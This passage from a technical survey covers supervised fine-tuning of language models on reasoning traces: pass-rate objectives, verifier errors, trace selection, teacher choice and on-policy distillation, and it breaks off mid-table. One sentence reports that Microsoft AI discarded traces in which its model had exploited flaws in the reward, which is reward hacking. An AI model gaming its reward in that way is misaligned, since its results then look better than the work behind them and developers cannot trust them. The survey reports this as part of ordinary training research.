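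$$\nabla \log p = \frac{\nabla p}{p} = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x)\big]$$

The SFT update for one trace is $\nabla \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x)$, so one SFT step on filtered traces newly sampled from the current model is also a reinforcement learning step.

Davis and Recht (2025) show in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that what that step maximises depends on how the updates are averaged. If developers pool all the correct traces, each problem counts in proportion to how often the model solves it, and the step follows the gradient of the average pass rate. If they first average the updates within each problem and then weight every problem equally, the step approximately follows the gradient of the average logarithm of the pass rate. *RL2ML* (2026) expresses the difference as a weight on each problem's pass-rate gradient $\nabla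 p$, which is 1 in the first case and $1/p$ in the second. On the logarithmic scale, raising a pass rate from 0.01 to 0.02 counts as much as raising it from 0.5 to 1.

The second case is only approximate because a problem with no correct trace among the N samples contributes nothing. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works out which objective the step then follows, and the result implies a weight of

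$$\frac{1-(1-p)^N}{p}$$

At a pass rate of 0.01 with 16 samples, this is about 15 instead of 100. More samples bring it closer to 100, so they change the objective as well as reducing noise.

Researchers favor different objectives. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer another objective to the plain pass rate, since a sufficiently flexible model would reach 100% on every problem under any of them. They show that GRPO belongs to the same family, with an objective close to the arcsine of the square root of the pass rate. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* argues for the logarithm of the pass rate and reports better results than GRPO in every setting tested. The two positions are compatible because training runs end long before every problem reaches 100%, and until then the weight an objective gives each problem determines which problems improve first.

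The equivalence with reinforcement learning holds for one step on fresh traces. That step changes the model, so the remaining traces in the batch come from a slightly older version. Developers can correct for this with importance weights, which multiply each token's contribution by the ratio of its current probability to its probability at the time of sampling. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, added such weights to RAFT with a limit on their size. The average score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on three mathematics benchmarks rose from 52.3% to 56.1%, close to the result with GRPO. When they removed the limit, the model scored lower than it had without weights.

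Many passes over the same traces take training further from the single step. The guarantee based on $q$ applies to the full distribution of correct traces, but the training set contains only a few of them. A model can memorise those few without getting better at new problems. Singh and colleagues suspect that this kind of overfitting caused the drop on APPS.

If a different model writes the traces, the update no longer follows the gradient of the student's own pass rate, even at the first step. It moves the student towards the teacher's successful traces, some of which the student would almost never have written. The lower bound on $\log p_\theta$ still holds with the teacher's filtered distribution in place of $q$, but it usually starts well below $\log p_\theta$ itself, so the student's pass rate can fall even as it fits the traces better. A good teacher's traces often help anyway. The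 smaller PaLM 2 model that Singh and colleagues trained did better when trained on a larger model's traces than on its own, probably because the larger model had solved more of the problems. A teacher can also supply traces for problems that the student never solves, which would otherwise add nothing to the training data.

### Three problems with sixteen traces each

Suppose a training set contains an easy problem with a pass rate of 0.9, a harder one at 0.2 and a very hard one at 0.01. If developers sample 16 traces for each, they get an average of 14.4, 3.2 and 0.16 correct traces. The last three columns of the table show how the kept traces divide on average between the problems with no cap, a cap of four per problem and a cap of one.

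| Pass rate | Expected correct traces | Chance of at least one | Share with no cap | Share with a cap of 4 | Share with a cap of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 14.4 | almost 100% | 81% | 57% | 47% |
| 0.2 | 3.2 | 97% | 18% | 41% | 46% |
| 0.01 | 0.16 | 15% | 1% | 2% | 7% |

Without a cap on traces per problem, 81% of the data comes from the problem with the least left to learn. Keeping one randomly chosen correct trace per problem gives each solved problem the same weight, which approximates the logarithmic objective. But it cuts the data from about 18 traces to two and loses the variety that helped the smaller models of Yuan and colleagues. A cap of four keeps seven traces on average and more than doubles the middle problem's share of the data compared with no cap.

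Singh and colleagues capped traces at ten per problem to stop easy problems from dominating. With their 32 samples per MATH problem, the cap would cut the easy problem here from about 29 traces to ten and leave the middle one almost unchanged at about six.

No cap helps with the very hard problem in the 85% of cases where the model doesn't solve it. Developers would need about 300 samples for a 95% chance of at least one correct trace. As an alternative, Davis and Recht describe sampling each problem until it yields a fixed number of correct traces, which follows the logarithmic objective exactly. Each correct trace then takes on average 1.1 samples for the easy problem, five for the middle one and 100 for the very hard one, so most of the computation goes to problems that the model can barely solve.

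The hints in STaR were another way to get traces for unsolved problems. They worked especially well on addition, where GPT-J's accuracy on two-digit sums rose from less than 1% to 32% after one round. Without hints, the model generally had to master sums of one length before it made progress on the next. On GSM8K, hints raised the final score only from 10.1% to 10.7%.

### When the verifier accepts wrong answers

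Rare problems also suffer most from errors in the verifier. Suppose it accepts every correct answer but also a fraction $\varepsilon$ of wrong ones, perhaps because a program passes a weak set of tests. The share of kept traces with a wrong answer is then

$$\frac{\varepsilon(1-p)}{p+\varepsilon(1-p)}$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 2%, about 2% of the kept traces are wrong for a problem with a pass rate of 0.5. At a pass rate of 0.05 the figure is about 28%, and at 0.01 it is 66%. The verifier is equally accurate in all three cases, but on harder problems it checks many more wrong answers for each correct one.

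A cap makes this worse because it gives more weight to hard problems. With this verifier, about 3% of the traces kept from the three example problems would be wrong without a cap, and 14% would be wrong with a cap of one per problem. Developers who want to train on hard problems therefore need a stricter verifier than the average error rate would suggest. Mistakenly rejecting correct answers is usually less harmful because it mainly reduces the amount of data.

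### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A verifier that judges every answer correctly can still accept bad traces. Zelikman and colleagues collected examples from CommonsenseQA, where guessing gives the right answer about 20% of the time and simple word association about 30%. One question asked where a small dog was likely to be barking after a squirrel ran up to its home. The model wrote that squirrels are not small dogs and concluded that the answer was "tree", which was correct. In another case, from an experiment in which the model saw hints during training, its reasoning supported an airport, but it gave the hinted answer, a train station.

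Filtering traces by their answers tends to improve the reasoning, provided that sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than flawed reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proves under this assumption that GRPO makes sound traces more likely, and Bayes' rule gives the same result for filtering. Suppose 30% of a model's traces reason soundly, and 90% of those reach the right answer. If 20% of flawed traces also reach it, as with guesses on a five-way test, filtering raises the share of sound traces from 30% to 66%. If only 1% do, as might happen with a numerical answer, the share rises to 97%. If a shortcut reaches the right answer as often as sound reasoning, filtering doesn't change the proportions of the two.

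Some direct evidence suggests that training improves the traces. Zelikman and colleagues asked 20 crowdworkers to rank traces for 50 questions that GPT-J had answered correctly both before and after training. The workers were 30% more likely to rank the trained model's trace higher. The sample was small, and the workers judged how well a trace justified the answer, so their rankings may reflect how convincing the trace was as much as whether it was sound.

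The way developers obtain extra traces can also lower their quality, but early teams disagreed about which technique was to blame. Zelikman and colleagues found that sampling with more randomness produced many more correct answers with bad reasoning. On addition, the model's written working became meaningless and learning stalled, so they preferred hints, which let the model work backwards from the correct answer. Singh and colleagues sampled successfully with that much randomness but rejected hints, which in their early tests led to many more solutions with a correct answer and faulty reasoning. The teams' different models may explain the disagreement. GPT-J could barely do the tasks at first, so extra randomness would mostly have added lucky guesses, while PaLM 2 could already solve many of its problems and had less need for hints.

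Yuan and colleagues used a Python check to remove traces with arithmetic errors in their intermediate steps. The check cannot detect a trace that reaches the right answer by coincidence, through correct arithmetic based on a misreading of the question.

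## Which traces are worth keeping

Developers who sample many traces per problem usually have to choose among them, because they end up with more than they want to train on. Two projects published results in 2025 that seem to conflict on how many traces to use. One got a strong reasoning model by training on 1,000 traces, while the other kept improving its model by adding more, up to 1.2 million.

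### A thousand examples or a million

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) began with 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and collected a trace for each from a Google Gemini reasoning model. They removed failed requests and badly formatted questions, then dropped every question that either of two Qwen models could solve, which left 24,496. They then repeatedly picked a random subject and drew one of its remaining questions, favouring those with long traces, until they had 1,000 examples in 50 subjects.

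Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a 32-billion-parameter chat model, on this set took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs and raised its AIME 2024 score from 26.7% to 50.0%. Training on all 59,000 traces gave 53.3% and used 394 GPU hours instead of 7. But AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and the 95% confidence interval for the effect of using all the traces runs from 13 points worse to 20 points better, so the experiment does not establish that the other 58,000 traces were useless. *LIMO* (2025), short for "Less is More for Reasoning", also used a small hand-picked set of hard problems.

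*OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments, each of which trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31,600 examples and averaged its scores over eight benchmarks in mathematics, code and science. Scores rose as the training set grew from 316 examples to 31,600, so the team scaled the best recipe up to 1.2 million. The final model scored 53.3% on AIME 2025, compared with 38.0% for DeepSeek's own 7-billion-parameter model, which was trained on 800,000 examples. The recipe also beat the small sets from s1 and *LIMO* when used to train the same model.

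These findings are compatible, since a thousand examples can produce a large first improvement and many more can add to it. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model, trained on 800,000 traces, reached 72.6% on AIME 2024. s1 achieved about half as much improvement with roughly one eight-hundredth of the data. Some of the remaining gap may come from the teacher, since DeepSeek used its own R1 model and s1 used Gemini.

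Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the student had already seen much reasoning in pretraining, and that the 1,000 examples merely "activate" the ability. If so, a base model that had seen less reasoning should gain less from the same traces. Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) report results that fit this prediction in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, where they trained several students on R1's traces for about 500,000 mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-7B then averaged 49.5% on five mathematics benchmarks, while Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, averaged 29.5%. The two models also differ in other ways, but half a million traces did not make up for their different starting points.

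### Correctness

An automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the final s1 traces correct. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the rest because they wanted the student to learn how to reason.

Guha and colleagues tested whether selecting correct answers improves training. They sampled 63,200 answers, applied a filter, and drew 31,600 examples from what remained. For mathematics, training on randomly drawn examples gave an average score of 41.6, compared with 40.0 for examples verified by a GPT model. The best filter for code was a small text classifier, and the best for science kept the eight longest answers. No filter in any subject beat training on everything by enough to justify the lost data, so they left the answers in the final set unfiltered.

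This seems surprising because the early methods depended on discarding wrong answers. In those experiments, a fairly weak model usually learned from its own attempts, many of which were useless, whereas a strong teacher's failed attempt may still contain pages of sound work. Filtering by correctness also removes the most traces from the hardest problems, which may be the most useful to the student. The GPT verifier presumably made some mistakes too.

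### Difficulty and variety of prompts

Choosing harder questions helped much more than filtering answers. For code, Guha and colleagues got the best results by asking GPT-4o-mini to rate each question's difficulty and keeping the hardest. For mathematics and science, they had a model answer each question and kept the questions with the longest answers. The best filters added about 6 points for code and 4 for mathematics compared with random choice.

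Muennighoff and colleagues compared several ways of choosing 1,000 examples from the s1 pool:

| Examples chosen by | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 36.7 | 90.6 | 52.0 |
| Variety of subjects only | 26.7 | 91.2 | 54.6 |
| Longest traces only | 33.3 | 90.4 | 59.6 |
| Quality, difficulty and variety together | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| No selection (all 59,000) | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 |

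Traces chosen by the combined criteria did far better on AIME than a random draw, but the difference was only four problems out of 30. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level science questions, the confidence interval for the same comparison includes zero. Selecting for variety without difficulty did worst on AIME, perhaps because it filled the training set with easy questions from many fields.

Variety can also mean drawing on more sources. Guha and colleagues ranked 27 sources of coding questions and trained on mixtures of the best ones. The top two gave an average score of 41.3, compared with 36.4 for the top 16. Each added source was weaker than those before it, so this result is better evidence about question quality than about variety. The best coding source gave an average score 17.2 points higher than the worst.

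The number of distinct questions mattered less than one might expect. With the size of the set fixed, 16 answers per question left room for only about 2,000 questions, yet the science score was 36.2, compared with 35.0 for one answer per question. In mathematics, four answers per question worked best and 16 came second. The team chose 16 for every subject because it gets the most data out of a limited supply of good questions.

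### Length and completeness

Training on short traces reduces the compute a model uses to answer but doesn't make it more accurate. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) sampled eight answers from Qwen3-8B to each of 13,000 mathematics problems, then trained the model on the shortest correct answer to each problem. Its average accuracy on seven benchmarks barely changed, from 69.9% to 69.7%, while its responses became 9% shorter. Guha and colleagues found a similarly small difference between training on their teacher model's shortest answers, which scored 41.1, and training on randomly chosen ones, which scored 41.6.

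Removing the longest traces from a whole dataset is more harmful, probably because many of them come from hard problems. When Li and colleagues dropped the longest 20% of their R1 traces, the average score fell by 2.9 points for Qwen3-8B and by 5.1 for Qwen2.5-7B. The loss for Qwen2.5-7B grew to 6.5 points when they raised the test-time limit from 32,000 to 96,000 tokens per answer.

A trace may not have to be complete, however. Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, cut out the middle of each trace and trained on the beginning and the end. Across the dataset this removed about 20% of the tokens. The average score on AIME 2024, GPQA Diamond and MATH500 rose in all four of their main comparisons:

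| Student | Training set | Full traces | Middle removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | s1 questions with R1 traces | 73.5 | 75.2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | s1 questions with R1 traces | 63.9 | 64.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 100,000 OpenThoughts examples | 65.8 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 100,000 OpenThoughts examples | 59.0 | 60.0 |

For the 32-billion-parameter model, nearly all of the gain came from one or two more AIME problems, so the safer conclusion is that removing the middle did no damage. The position of the cut does matter. Deleting steps at random lowered the same model's score to 70.9, and having Claude compress the traces lowered it to 60.1. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the middle contains many repeated checks and abandoned attempts, and that the student model can fill the gap from its existing knowledge.

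### The teacher and its fit with the student

A model that is better at solving problems is not always a better teacher. Guha and colleagues compared R1 with QwQ-32B, a smaller open reasoning model from the Qwen team. R1 does better on several benchmarks, by 8 points on GPQA Diamond and 23 on JEEBench, a set of questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Yet models trained on QwQ-32B's traces scored higher than those trained on R1's, by 1.9 points with code questions and 2.6 with mathematics. Models trained on traces from a third teacher, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, scored more than 10 points below both groups.

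Changing the teacher can matter more than selecting problems carefully. In *AIR*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained the same 32-billion-parameter student as in s1 and averaged its scores on four benchmarks. With Gemini's traces, 1,000 random problems gave 47.9 and the curated s1 problems gave 56.5. R1's traces raised these scores to 60.0 and 65.4, so random problems with R1's traces beat curated problems with Gemini's.

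The best teacher is not always the one whose traces the student fits most easily, as measured by its training loss. Li and colleagues collected traces for the same 500,000 problems from R1-0528, an updated version of R1, and from gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and kept only traces with correct answers. Students reached a much lower loss on R1-0528's traces, about 0.2 to 0.3 against 0.6, but solved fewer new problems. Training on gpt-oss-120b's traces instead raised the average score by about 5 points for each of three Qwen students and by 21 points for Llama 3.1 8B. Neither training for longer nor allowing longer answers at test time closed the gap.

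The average loss was misleading because R1's traces contain a higher proportion of routine tokens, such as simple arithmetic, which are easy to predict. On words that mark a turn in the reasoning, such as "perhaps" or "thus", the student's loss was high for both teachers' traces. Li and colleagues also had a language model label every step in a sample of traces. In R1's traces, 33.3% of steps proposed a new approach, compared with 22.5% for gpt-oss-120b, and R1 more often moved from one proposal to the next without developing either. Qwen3-8B learned this pattern from R1's traces and sometimes returned to ideas it had already abandoned.

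To test this explanation, the team removed the 10% of R1 traces with the highest share of steps containing words such as "perhaps" and "another". The average score rose by 0.8 points for Qwen3-8B and 1.8 for Qwen2.5-7B. With the higher token limit, the gain for Qwen2.5-7B was 3.6 points. Removing the 10% with the lowest share slightly lowered the scores, which makes it less likely that the gain came just from having fewer traces. With the standard token limit, every filtered version of the R1 set still led to lower scores than the unfiltered traces from gpt-oss-120b.

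How well the result on incomplete traces generalizes also depends on the teacher's style. When Li and colleagues deleted 10% of steps at random, students of gpt-oss-120b lost more performance than students of R1. Hwang and colleagues used traces from R1 and QwQ-32B, so cutting the middle from more tightly argued traces could do more harm than they found.

### Olmo 3's public training set

For most strong reasoning models, outsiders cannot see how developers selected their reasoning traces. But the Allen Institute for AI released the data from every stage of training for Olmo 3 (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), including about 2.27 million examples for SFT on reasoning traces. The prompts cover mathematics, coding, instruction following and general conversation, and the teachers were QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. For each coding prompt, the team sampled up to 16 responses and used tests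 to filter out faulty programs.

The number of samples and one of the teachers match the OpenThoughts recipe, but the filter does not. Guha and colleagues skipped filtering mainly because it removed data without improving the model. With 16 attempts at each prompt, filtering loses less data, because at least one attempt usually produces a correct program even when the teacher fails most of the time. General conversation has no comparable test of correctness, so the quality of the traces depends more on the teacher and the choice of prompts.

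Olmo 3 also shows why the size of an SFT set can be misleading. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instructions and reasoning traces in the 100 billion tokens they used to train the base model between general pretraining and a final stage on long documents. The model had therefore already been trained on traces before it was fine-tuned on the 2.27 million examples. This earlier data is also public, so researchers can study how it affects later training. They cannot do this with the Qwen models used in most of the experiments above, because Qwen's developers have not released the pretraining data.

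### Self-distillation in MAI-Thinking-1

Microsoft AI chose among traces its own model had written. During reinforcement learning on science, mathematics and coding problems, the team periodically collected traces and used them for SFT on a checkpoint from before reinforcement learning. It then resumed reinforcement learning from the result. This self-distillation transferred progress to newer base models and helped the team recover training runs that had become unstable. It also let the team discard traces in which the model had exploited flaws in the reward.

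Training on about a million traces was enough for the student to match the model that had produced them. Much larger sets added little benefit and risked narrowing the range of the student's responses, which would leave less for later reinforcement learning to explore. Including traces with wrong answers worked about as well as using only correct ones. The team still kept only correct traces, since it had far more than a million of them.

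After reinforcement learning resumed, models trained on traces from several late checkpoints did better than models trained on traces from the last checkpoint alone. Microsoft AI's tentative explanation is that a mixture of strong checkpoints gives more varied traces. Reusing existing traces also avoided the compute needed to sample new ones. Including traces from very early checkpoints noticeably lowered performance, and the model needed many more steps to recover. Training on traces from runs with a shorter length limit could also make the model forget how to handle long texts, so the team mixed in some data from the final stage of base-model training.

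For a fixed number of tokens, using more prompts worked better than using more traces per prompt. Choosing traces at random also outperformed several more elaborate strategies, including picking the shortest traces. Microsoft AI gives no scores for these comparisons, so the size of the differences is unknown.

The finding on prompts differs from that of Guha and colleagues, who saw little benefit from more questions. The two teams wanted different things from their data. Guha and colleagues tested the student straight after SFT, while Microsoft AI wanted a model whose responses were still varied enough for it to keep learning. Microsoft AI also had more than 5 million problems, so it had less need to reuse them.

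Even traces chosen at random probably reflected some earlier selection. The reinforcement learning run trained only on problems with a pass rate between 10% and 80%, and until the last extension of the length limit, its reward included a penalty for long responses, which was stronger on easier problems. Because the run had already selected for difficulty and discouraged padding, a further filter had less to improve.

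### How much cleverer selection adds

In *Reasoning Quality Emerges Early*, Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026) report that scoring traces individually, by their openings, does beat random choice. They add random noise to the weights of a pretrained model and measure its loss on the first 100 tokens, where a trace usually restates the problem. A high loss indicates a hard problem. They then group the traces of hard problems by their loss on the first 1,000 tokens under several altered versions of the model, and sample from every group to get variety.

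They used this method to choose 1,000 examples from about 23,000 medical questions and tested the student models on ten medical benchmarks. It beat the next-best selection method by 1.1 points for Qwen2.5-7B and by 1.7 for Llama 3.1 8B. The advantage over unselected data was larger, with accuracy falling from 57.7% to 54.1% when they removed every component of the method. This is a real gain, particularly since earlier filtering had already removed wrong answers and easy questions from the pool. The method processes up to 91% fewer tokens during selection than competing methods, but it needs a model that has already had similar fine-tuning. In the main medical experiment, that model had been trained on the entire pool.

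Liu and colleagues looked for traces that rely heavily on retrieving earlier information. They disabled the 5% of a model's attention heads most responsible for copying from earlier text and kept the traces whose loss rose by the largest proportion. Training on 1,000 of these examples scored about 7 points higher than training on random ones, whether the traces came from Gemini or R1. Compared with the curated s1 set, the selected examples scored 1.7 points lower with Gemini's traces and 1.7 points higher with R1's. Each score comes from a single run, and a 1.7-point difference amounts to about two AIME problems, since one problem moves the four-benchmark average by 0.8 points.

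Liu and colleagues also gave double weight in training to the 20% of steps that depended most on these heads, which raised the average from 65.4 to 70.3. Giving extra weight to random steps had almost no effect. They used three of the same benchmarks to compare settings for the share of steps and the amount of weight, so the gain would probably be smaller on new tests. They report that a model trained on their 1,000 selected examples beat DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model, which was trained on 800,000. They list the DeepSeek model at 58.3% on AIME 2024, but Muennighoff and colleagues list it at 72.6% and Ettinger and colleagues at 70.3%. With either of those scores, the DeepSeek model has the higher average.

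The table puts these gains beside those from simpler decisions. The benchmarks differ from row to row, so only the rough sizes are comparable.

| Decision | Change in average score | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Traces from gpt-oss-120b instead of R1-0528 | +5 for Qwen students, +21 for Llama | Li and colleagues |
| Two coding sources instead of 16 | +4.9 | Guha and colleagues |
| Harder questions instead of random ones | +4 to +6 | Guha and colleagues |
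| Removing the 10% of traces that branch most, by keywords | +0.8 to +3.6 | Li and colleagues |
| Removing the middle of each trace | +0.6 to +1.7 | Hwang and colleagues |
| Scoring traces by their opening, against the next-best method | +1.1 to +1.7 | Jin and colleagues |
| Scoring traces by attention heads, against the curated s1 set | −1.7 to +1.7 | Liu and colleagues |

The choice of teacher and questions generally matters more than refinements in how developers score individual traces. Those refinements may still be worthwhile for small sets, where a few poor examples take up a noticeable share of the training. Jin and colleagues and Liu and colleagues mostly chose about 1,000 examples. Microsoft AI found random selection good enough when it drew about a million.

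## Where traces enter the published recipes of large models

In most experiments on trace selection, researchers fine-tune a student model once and test it immediately. By contrast, developers of large models train on traces at several points in one pipeline. Some add traces near the end of base-model training. Others use them to give reinforcement learning a better starting point, to carry the results of one training run into a new model, or to merge several specialist models into one. In 2026, many developers switched to on-policy distillation to merge specialists.

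### Traces in mid-training

Olmo 3 first trained on reasoning traces in mid-training, the stage after general pretraining that uses a smaller, more carefully chosen mixture of text. Ettinger and colleagues made two new sets of traces for this stage, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. One set covers tasks, such as debugging a program or working back from an answer to the original problem, that need skills like backtracking. For the other, the team used programs to generate the problems and check the answers, and kept only the correct traces.

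The team tested the two sets by comparing two short runs of 5 billion tokens, one on web text alone and one that included the traces.

| Test | Web text only | With traces |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (word problems) | 18.4 | 26.8 |
| Minerva (harder mathematics) | 6.3 | 13.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 7.9 | 19.5 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge) | 55.2 | 53.7 |
| GenQA (questions with written answers) | 53.7 | 52.9 |

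Both runs used the same number of tokens, so the traces replaced some web text, which may explain the small losses on the last two tests.

Giving even more weight to reasoning made the trade-off steeper. A 100-billion-token mixture of mathematics, code, traces and some web text scored 60.8 on mathematics, compared with 57.3 for the final Olmo 3 mixture. But it scored lower than the final mixture on GenQA (65.9 compared with 73.1) and on multiple-choice questions outside science (69.6 compared with 77.4). The team had also removed all question-answering and instruction data from this mixture, so the traces may account for only part of the loss.

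The losses disappeared in a broad mixture. Ettinger and colleagues trained on the same total of 100 billion tokens with and without traces and instruction data, and scores rose in every group of tests when they included both. Mathematics rose from 43.1 to 48.7, code from 23.3 to 24.4 and GenQA from 66.7 to 68.1. Elsewhere in the project, two runs that differed only in their random seed ended 1.3 points apart on mathematics, so chance probably does not explain the mathematics gain but could explain some of the smaller ones. The team added or removed the two kinds of data together, so the test cannot show how much the traces alone contributed.

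Traces can also get into a base model by accident. DeepSeek-AI trained the base model behind R1 only on web pages and e-books. But *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that the model had probably seen a good deal of written reasoning before R1-Zero's reinforcement learning began. Microsoft AI used no synthetic text in pretraining and tried to remove AI-generated pages from its sources, so MAI-Thinking-1 comes closer to starting reinforcement learning from a model that had never seen a trace.

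### A starting point for reinforcement learning

Microsoft AI began reinforcement learning without first fine-tuning on traces. Its first prompt, borrowed from DeepSeek, told the model to reason before answering. The team capped responses at 8,000 tokens, then doubled the cap repeatedly until it reached 128,000. The team states, as a design principle rather than an experimental finding, that models should learn abilities instead of inheriting them, because abilities copied from another model are less robust and harder to steer.

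R1-Zero started in much the same way, but its traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek-AI therefore added a "cold start", a round of SFT on thousands of cleaned-up traces:

1. The team sampled several traces from R1-Zero for each of several thousand prompts.
2. It kept traces with a correct answer and a readable format, and removed those with repetition or mixed languages.
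3. Human annotators rewrote some traces in a more conversational style.
4. A language model rewrote others in the same style, and people checked the results.

The motive was mainly to improve the product, since users tend to prefer reasoning that reads like a person thinking aloud. DeepSeek-AI warns that this style mostly reflects the company's own choices and may lead people to trust the model more than they should. After the cold start, the model followed instructions better than R1-Zero but did worse on AIME, which the team attributes to the small number of examples. During the reinforcement learning that followed, the team rewarded traces for staying in one language to make them more readable, although this slightly lowered performance.

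Later developers have used far more traces at this stage. Xiaomi's team fine-tuned MiMo-V2-Flash on millions of examples, with responses generated by its own specialised models. NVIDIA relied heavily on other developers' open models. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) lists 3.7 million mathematics examples from two versions of DeepSeek-V3.2 and 3.5 million programming traces from gpt-oss-120b, along with many smaller sets.

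NVIDIA also selected traces by how the model had worked, as well as by its result. For software tasks, the team discarded attempts that edited code without ever running tests, cycled between edits and tests without making progress, or spent most of their time reading files. It also checked for debugging code left in the final patch. For GPU programs, it rejected candidates that failed to compile or gave wrong results, then kept the fastest of the rest. Such filters can catch some bad habits that a check on the final answer would miss.

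### Carrying gains forward

After R1's first round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-AI used the resulting checkpoint to generate data for another round of SFT. The team sampled several traces per prompt and kept only those with correct answers. It also added problems that simple rules could not grade, and used DeepSeek-V3 to compare those answers with a reference. The team dropped traces with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code because they were too hard to read, which left about 600,000 reasoning examples.

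About 200,000 more examples covered other tasks, including writing, factual questions and translation. Many came from the data DeepSeek-AI had already used to fine-tune DeepSeek-V3. For some tasks, the team prompted DeepSeek-V3 to write a trace before the answer, but simple messages such as "hello" got a reply without a trace. With the full set, one model could learn from the reinforcement learning run and also train on tasks outside mathematics and code.

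Microsoft AI used the same technique to merge three specialist models, one trained in science, mathematics and competitive programming, one in agentic work (multi-step tasks that require tools) and one in helpfulness and safety. It then fine-tuned a single model on traces from all three. For the first two specialists, it took correct traces from several checkpoints, favouring later ones, and removed only degenerate reasoning. For the third, it also used AI judges and simple rules to score style, structure and known defects.

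The mixtures look very different when measured in tokens rather than examples. The token shares for R1 below are calculated from DeepSeek-AI's example counts and average lengths.

| Model | Kind of data | Share of examples | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | mathematics, code, science and logic | 78% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | general | 22% | 6% |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | science, mathematics and coding | 56% | 89% |
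| MAI-Thinking-1 | agentic tasks | 11% | 9% |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | helpfulness and safety | 33% | 2% |

In Microsoft AI's mixture, the average science, mathematics or coding example is roughly 25 times as long as the average helpfulness or safety example. The team found it important to balance the mixture by number of examples. Helpfulness and safety examples made up a third of the mixture but only a tiny share of its tokens, so token counts alone could make this training seem unimportant. The small token share did not harm helpfulness or safety in practice. A final, lighter round of reinforcement learning followed the merger.

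### On-policy distillation

A student trained on stored traces gets no practice in continuing its own text, mistakes included, a mismatch that researchers call exposure bias. On-policy distillation avoids it by having the student write the text during training. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, describe the version Xiaomi used for MiMo-V2-Flash:

1. Fine-tune the base model on a broad set of examples.
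2. Train a separate copy for each domain with reinforcement learning. These copies become the teachers.
3. Go back to the model from step 1, which becomes the student, and have it respond to prompts from every domain.
4. Pass each response to the teacher for that domain, which computes its own probabilities for the next token at every position.
5. Adjust the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, and repeat from step 3.

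The teacher only has to process the response, which is much faster than generating one, so it added almost no time to Xiaomi's runs. The teachers and the student were all trained from the same model, so their probabilities are similar at the start, which Ma and colleagues found critical for stable training.

Let $h_t$ be the prompt and everything the student has written before position $t$, $\pi_\theta$ the student and $\pi_T$ the teacher. The reverse KL divergence at that position is

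$$D_t = \sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid h_t)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid h_t)}{\pi_T(v \mid h_t)}$$

where $v$ runs over every possible next token. It has the same form as the penalty in RLHF, with the teacher in place of the starting model. Training minimises the average of $D_t$ over the positions in each response the student writes.

SFT on stored traces differs in that the text comes from the teacher and the loss corresponds to the forward KL divergence, which weights each token by the teacher's probability instead of the student's. Forward KL heavily penalises a student for giving a low probability to any continuation the teacher often uses. Reverse KL penalises it for favouring tokens the teacher would rarely choose but allows it to ignore some of the teacher's alternatives, so the student tends to settle on continuations the teacher gives a high probability.

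Suppose a student has just written that 7 × 8 = 54, and only three words could come next:

| Next word | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | log(teacher/student) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "so" | 40% | 10% | −1.39 |
| "then" | 40% | 30% | −0.29 |
| "wait" | 20% | 60% | +1.10 |

Training makes "wait" more likely and "so" less likely. A teacher model that rarely makes a particular mistake would have almost no stored traces showing how to recover from it. Reinforcement learning with a verifier could eventually teach the same habit, but it usually gives one reward to the whole response, without indicating which word mattered.

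The reverse KL at this position is 0.45. Xiaomi's team estimates it from only the word the student wrote, without calculating the full sum, which gives 1.39, 0.29 or −1.10 depending on the word. These estimates average 0.45 over many samples, but any single one can be far off. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) cites this noise as a common cause of unstable training, so DeepSeek-AI calculates the sum over the whole vocabulary. With more than 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary and over ten teachers, storing every probability would take too much space, so the team stores the output of each teacher's last internal layer and recomputes the probabilities when needed.

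The distillation loss doesn't depend on whether the answer is right, so the student learns from its failed attempts as well as its successes. Developers have already used rewards to select for good answers while training the teachers. Xiaomi's team normally adds an outcome reward too, which lets the student improve beyond what it can learn from its teachers.

### How well the specialists merge

Ma and colleagues compared ways of merging three teachers, using a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The table includes SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software issues. In the last column, 0 is the score of the model before merging and 1 is the score of the specialist teachers, averaged over the three domains.

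| Method | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | IFEval | SWE-bench Verified | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45.4 | 54.5 | 84.2 | 35.8 | 0 |
| Specialist teachers | 54.8 | 63.7 | 95.5 | 51.2 | 1 |
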